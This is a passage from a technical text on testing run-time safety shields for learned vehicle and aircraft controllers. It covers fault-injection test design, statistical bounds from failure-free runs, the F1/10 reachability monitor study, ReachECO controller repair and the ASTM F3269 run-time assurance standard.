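For the Cessna Citation, the missing part exists separately in the database of flight envelopes described earlier, which limits the commands to a simulated Citation after damage. The controller used with that database was not trained by reinforcement learning. Adding such limits could also help the adaptive layer. When the elevator could move only 2.5° either way, the aircraft could not reach the commanded pitch, but the learning method kept changing the controller's weights to reduce the error. With all three policies, adaptation roughly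 doubled the sideslip error in that test. If the envelope first reduced the pitch command to one the aircraft could follow, and the controller learned from the reduced command, an unreachable pitch target would no longer keep driving weight changes after the elevator had reached its limit.

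## Testing the shielded, reconfigurable system

A detector, a safe set and a backup controller can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined. Suppose the car's detector reports the loss of half the braking force within 0.5 s, as specified, and the new safe set correctly requires a gap of 50 m at 20 m/s. If the brakes weaken when the car is traveling at that speed 55 m from an obstacle, it covers 10 m before the shield loads the new set. The remaining 45 m is too short to stop in, so the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s although every part worked as designed. Engineers therefore have to test each part separately and then the whole chain, with faults timed to occur at bad moments.

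### Checking the parts

1. Model: Record the vehicle's motion, healthy and with each expected fault, and check that every new measurement lies within the set the model predicts. If the sensors are working, a single measurement outside that set shows that an error bound is too small.
2. Safe set: Simulate the backup controller from states just inside the boundary, against the worst modelled disturbance. No run should fail. If runs from just outside the boundary also succeed, the set is smaller than it needs to be.
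3. Backup controller: Repeat some of these runs on the vehicle with its real actuators and state estimates. Continue each run until the vehicle reaches a condition it can sustain, such as standing still.
4. Computing time: Measure the time from sensor reading to actuator command on the vehicle's own computer, with all its other programs running. The worst case may be longer than the longest time observed, so also delay the shield's answer on purpose and check that the vehicle follows its stored plan.
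5. Switch between shields: Load a new shield while the vehicle is moving. The safe set, backup controller and stored plan must change together. A car that loads the 50 m limit but keeps a stopping plan based on 8 m/s² of braking will crash if it ever needs that plan.
6. Detection errors: Bypass the detector and give the shield a fault parameter that is late, wrong or missing.

The simulator should use different equations from the shield, because otherwise the tests could not reveal an error in the shield's equations. A simulator that runs the shield more often than the real computer does will also hide late activation between samples.

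### A fault-injection matrix

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, in simulation or on the vehicle. A matrix for the braking car could vary five factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Fault type | Weak brakes, stuck brakes, biased range sensor, no range readings |
| Severity | Mild, moderate, severe |
| State at onset | Far inside the new safe set, 1 m inside its boundary, 1 m outside it, at the old boundary, during an intervention |
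| Detection delay | 0 s, 0.2 s, 0.5 s, never detected |
| Error in the estimated severity | 10% too low, none, 10% too high |

The estimates should err in both directions, because underestimating the friction also made cars leave the track in the friction-mismatch tests.

The full matrix has 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 720 combinations. At 30 runs each, the total is 21,600 runs, which is practical in simulation but not on a test track. For hardware, engineers can choose a smaller set in which every pair of levels occurs together at least once. This takes at least 20 combinations and usually not many more. The smaller set can miss failures that need three conditions at once, such as a severe fault, an onset near the boundary and late detection, so engineers should add the most dangerous of these combinations by hand.

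The state at fault onset largely determines the result of a test run. With the half-second delay from the opening example, the car stops in time if the gap at onset is at least 60 m. Between 50 and 60 m it crashes only because of the delay, and below 50 m it would crash even without the delay. A test that combines these groups can produce almost any crash rate, depending on how many runs come from each.

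Some tests need a sequence of events:

- Repeated faults: The braking force falls to 70% and later to 50%. This checks whether the detector discards its old interval after each alarm.
- A fault that comes and goes: This can expose rapid switching between shields or policies.
- A fault during a shield update: The shield starts a 2 s computation for brakes at 50%, and after 1 s the force falls to 40%. The finished set requires 50 m at 20 m/s, but the car now needs 62.5 m. The shield should reject the outdated set and continue its temporary action.
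- No fault: Long healthy runs are needed to measure false alarms.

Scaling the brake command in software makes a fault easy to repeat, but it leaves out side effects such as a car pulling to one side. At least a few tests should therefore use physically damaged parts.

### What to measure and compare

- Violations: the share of runs that enter the failure set, reported separately for the three groups of onset states.
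- Intervention rate: reported separately for the time before the fault, during the detection delay and after the update.
- Detection: false alarms per hour of healthy operation, the share of faults missed, and the full range of delays.
- Recoveries: among runs in which the fault leaves the vehicle outside its new safe set, the share that return to it without a failure. For the others, the impact speed shows how much harm the controller avoided.
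- Missed deadlines: the share of control steps at which the shield's answer is late, and the longest series of late answers.
- Task performance: the return or the share of completed tasks, with unfinished runs counted separately from failures. Otherwise a car that never moves gets a perfect safety score and its uselessness goes unrecorded.

A count of violations doesn't distinguish a near miss from a wide clearance. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) also reports the minimum time to collision in each run, the time the monitor takes to decide, and the share of time the untrusted controller is in control. The minimum time to collision can reveal a shrinking margin before any run fails.

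To find out what each component contributes, engineers should change one thing at a time and keep the starting states, disturbances and fault times the same:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Healthy vehicle with and without the shield | The shield's protection and its cost to the task |
| Damaged vehicle with the old shield or the correct new one | The benefit of updating the safe set |
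| True fault parameter at once or after the detector's delay | The cost of the delay |
| True fault parameter or the detector's estimate, with equal delay | The cost of estimation error |
| Accurately computed safe set or learned one | The effect of the network's errors |
| Old or retrained policy under the same new shield | The benefit of retraining |
| Full system or backup controller alone | The policy's contribution |

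### What a result without failures proves

If each run has a probability *p* of a violation, the chance of *n* independent runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If 30 test runs produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a violation per run is 9.5%. If the true probability were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such test series would be free of violations. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a violation, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. A single violation in 30 runs raises the bound to about 15%.

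The bound applies only to the distribution of conditions the engineers sampled. If every fault began at a gap of 70 m, the bound does not cover faults that begin at 55 m. The runs must also be independent. Thirty flights on one afternoon have the same weather, battery type and sensor calibration, so they provide less information than 30 flights in varied conditions.

Pooling the results of several conditions gives a smaller upper bound, but it applies only to the average across those conditions. If 16 conditions have 30 clean runs each, the 480 runs together give a bound of 0.6% on the average, while the bound for any single condition is still 9.5%.

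Fault-injection tests measure the probability of a violation given that the fault occurs. If the brakes lose half their force on one trip in 100,000, an upper bound of 9.5% on that probability means at most about one crash from this fault per million trips. This calculation requires a reliable fault rate and test runs that inject the fault in situations representative of those where it occurs in use.

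### Checking a learned value function by sampling

Engineers can test a learned safe set in the same way. They draw random states, simulate the vehicle from each one under its backup controller, and compare the smallest margin in each simulation with the network's value for that starting state.

Scenario optimisation uses such samples to choose a setting and bound how often it will fail. Here the setting is a threshold δ, and the shield accepts a state only if its learned value is above δ. Suppose the car crashed from some of 2,995 sampled states, and the highest learned value among those unsafe states is 1.8 m. Setting δ to 1.8 m excludes all of them. Because the engineers chose only one number from the data, the formula for clean runs still applies. With 95% confidence, a new state from the same distribution has at most a 0.1% chance of being both accepted and unsafe. Choosing more settings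 from the same data would require more samples for the same guarantee.

This percentage refers to all sampled states. If the shield accepts only a quarter of them, up to 0.4% of the accepted states may be unsafe.

Conformal prediction, used earlier to bound perception errors, can instead correct the network's learned values. For each sampled state, the engineers subtract the margin the vehicle achieved from the learned value to get the error. With 999 samples, they take the 990th smallest error, say 1.2 m, and subtract it from every learned value. For a new state from the same distribution, the corrected value has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding the achieved margin.

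The 99% figure is an average over possible sets of calibration samples. For any one set, the true error rate typically lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The figure is also an average over states, so the errors could be concentrated near the boundary of the safe set, where a demanding policy may keep the vehicle much of the time. If the simulations draw disturbances at random, neither method covers the worst disturbance.

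A new fault invalidates both guarantees because it changes what happens from the same starting state. Suppose engineers test a perfect value function for the healthy car at 20 m/s, with gaps spread evenly from 25 to 100 m. They will find no failures, however many states they sample. If the brakes then lose half their force, the car can no longer stop within gaps shorter than 50 m, so a third of the tested states are unsafe.

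Engineers can include the fault parameter among the sampled quantities, but the guarantee is then an average over faults. If 1% of the samples have severe faults and the overall failure rate is 0.1%, all the failures could be in that 1%, making the failure rate for severe faults 10%. Sampling each class of fault separately avoids this problem. The samples should also include the detector's errors, since the shield will use an estimate of the fault parameter. The guarantee still won't cover kinds of fault left out of the sampling.

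### A runtime monitor on small racing cars

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) reported earlier measurements of this kind in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. They tested four learned steering controllers on the F1/10, an open-source, one-tenth-scale racing car. Two of the controllers had learned by imitating a path-following controller and two by reinforcement learning. None had seen obstacles in training.

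Twenty times a second, the monitor computes boxes that cover the states the car could reach in the next second if the proposed steering command stayed fixed. If a box touches a wall or an obstacle, the monitor repeats the calculation with a smaller time step, because large boxes can overlap an obstacle that the car would miss. If a box still touches a wall or an obstacle when the calculation ends, a separate collision-avoidance controller takes over. The learned controller regains control only after its commands have looked safe for 25 control periods, or 1.25 s.

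Musau and colleagues ran 1,440 simulations, 30 for each of 48 conditions, and counted 93 collisions, a rate of 6.5%. Of these, 53 happened with the imitation controllers at 1.5 m/s, the highest speed. If the runs were spread evenly over the conditions, that is 53 of 240 runs, or 22%, compared with about 3% of the other runs.

A longer prediction horizon eliminated these 53 collisions in later runs. The researchers had chosen a one-second horizon based on how long the real car took to stop, but the simulator modelled friction differently and needed a longer one. A brake fault can also make a horizon too short, by increasing the time the car needs to stop.

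The monitor also checks only where the learned controller's command leads, not whether the backup controller could still prevent a collision afterwards. Miller and colleagues use a three-state example to show that such a monitor can hand over control too late, and that a longer horizon does not always fix this. In their simulations of cars and aircraft following a leader, such monitors often allowed safety violations. Switching to the backup controller at the edge of its invariant set avoids this but can prevent some harmless uses of the learned controller.

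On the real car, none of the 80 runs ended in a collision. With five runs in each of 16 conditions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision rate is 3.7% averaged across conditions but 45% for any one condition. The track had no obstacles and was mostly less than a metre wide, and the learned controllers controlled the car for only 9% to 26% of the time on average. The result is therefore mainly evidence about the backup controller, which nobody had formally verified. The tabulated results do not include runs with the backup controller alone, which would show whether the learned controllers contributed anything.

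The timing results also depend on the track. With a budget of 25 ms per check, the average calculation took 9 to 11 ms, and at most 0.07% of checks in any condition overran. With a 10 ms budget, 0.5% to 1.7% overran, and the higher rate is about one late answer every three seconds. In some conditions with the 25 ms budget, the longest times varied so much between runs that at least one check probably took longer than the whole 50 ms control period. The car's computer did not use a real-time operating system, which could have enforced the deadlines more strictly.

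These averages may underestimate computation times on a wider track. The monitor stops each calculation as soon as it finds a possible collision, and on the narrow track it found them constantly. Musau and colleagues note that runs with fewer unsafe findings generally took longer to compute. A timing test therefore needs many safe states, in which the monitor has to finish the whole calculation.

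The extended study, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, adds races against a second car. The monitor predicts the other car's motion by assuming that it keeps its speed and direction for the next second, so a test matrix for this system should include an opponent that brakes or swerves.

### Repairing a policy that fails verification

When a test finds a dangerous action, engineers can retrain the policy, but this may change its behaviour elsewhere and cause new failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only selected actions in learned controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one action per cell.

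The method computes the reachable states under the controller until it finds a possible violation, then searches for other actions that avoid it. If none exists at that step, it moves back one step and searches again. In the toy version of the braking car, a policy that coasts at gap 6 and speed 3 arrives at gap 3 and speed 3, where even braking leads to a crash, so the repair has to make the car brake at gap 6. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver then combines them, and verification continues with the new controller.

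ReachECO can end without an answer. If it returns a repaired controller, that controller is safe for the verified number of steps, provided that the model's reachable sets contain every real motion. If the reachable set stops growing, the guarantee has no time limit.

For a car following another at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five controllers tested. Given the exact set of states from which a crash was unavoidable, it took about 2 s and changed the action in 8% of the cells, whereas repeatedly retraining and verifying the same type of controller took 25 s and changed the action in 97%. Given only the collision states, and with full braking as the only available repair, ReachECO took 19 s.

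Another test shows the limits of random trials. A controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.3% with 95% confidence, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, and the controller then passed verification. The sampled runs almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the cells contain rare failures that the runs missed, or whether the reachable sets were too large and the original controller was already safe.

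Engineers could apply the method to a damaged vehicle by verifying the policy against a model of the fault. The repaired policy would then need fewer interventions from the shield. The paper does not test this. Repairs take seconds to a minute, so they suit preparation before a trip better than an emergency. The benchmarks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the main remaining challenge.

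### What the aircraft standard asks for

In aviation, a shield is a form of run-time assurance. The main standard is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards organisation ASTM lists as active. It is written with unmanned aircraft in mind and covers any function that has not gone through the usual design checks, including machine learning. In one of its examples, the unchecked function is the pilot of an F-16 fighter, and a system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

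The standard requires the monitor to

- evaluate the behaviour of the function or the aircraft continuously,
- detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state,
- activate a suitable backup controller early enough to keep the aircraft within its limits, and
- select exactly one source of commands at any time.

The backup controller may use only checked data, must have its output ready when it is selected, and must keep the aircraft within the limits. It should also signal the monitor when it cannot provide an output. Designers must account for all delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jumps when switching controllers, and detect failures in the monitor and backup controller themselves. The standard also recommends keeping the false-alarm rate acceptable and taking measures against frequent switching, but it leaves the permitted rate to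 each aircraft's specification.

A safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor and backup controller. In *ASTM F3269*, an article on the draft standard, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021) explain that both need the same level of assurance as the function they protect would otherwise have needed. It would probably be hard to meet the highest level with a neural value function supported only by statistical evidence.

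The standard allows limits that change during flight, but requires designers to determine them in advance. It also warns that changing limits may be imprecise and need an extra margin. A database of safe sets for known faults meets that first requirement fairly easily. For a set computed after the fault, the designers would presumably have to assure the algorithm that computes it.

Designers must also calculate the system's coverage, the operating conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup controller can keep the aircraft safe, and ensure that the system operates only within it. The braking car, for example, leaves its coverage if it loses half its braking force at 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle. Operation outside the coverage is beyond the standard's scope, so the standard gives no guidance on limiting the harm.

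Standards specific to machine learning are still in development. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report that assesses run-time assurance among other methods, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, were aiming to publish joint guidelines for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, in June 2026. EUROCAE also lists a draft report on how reinforcement learning fits these guidelines, with publication planned for June 2027.
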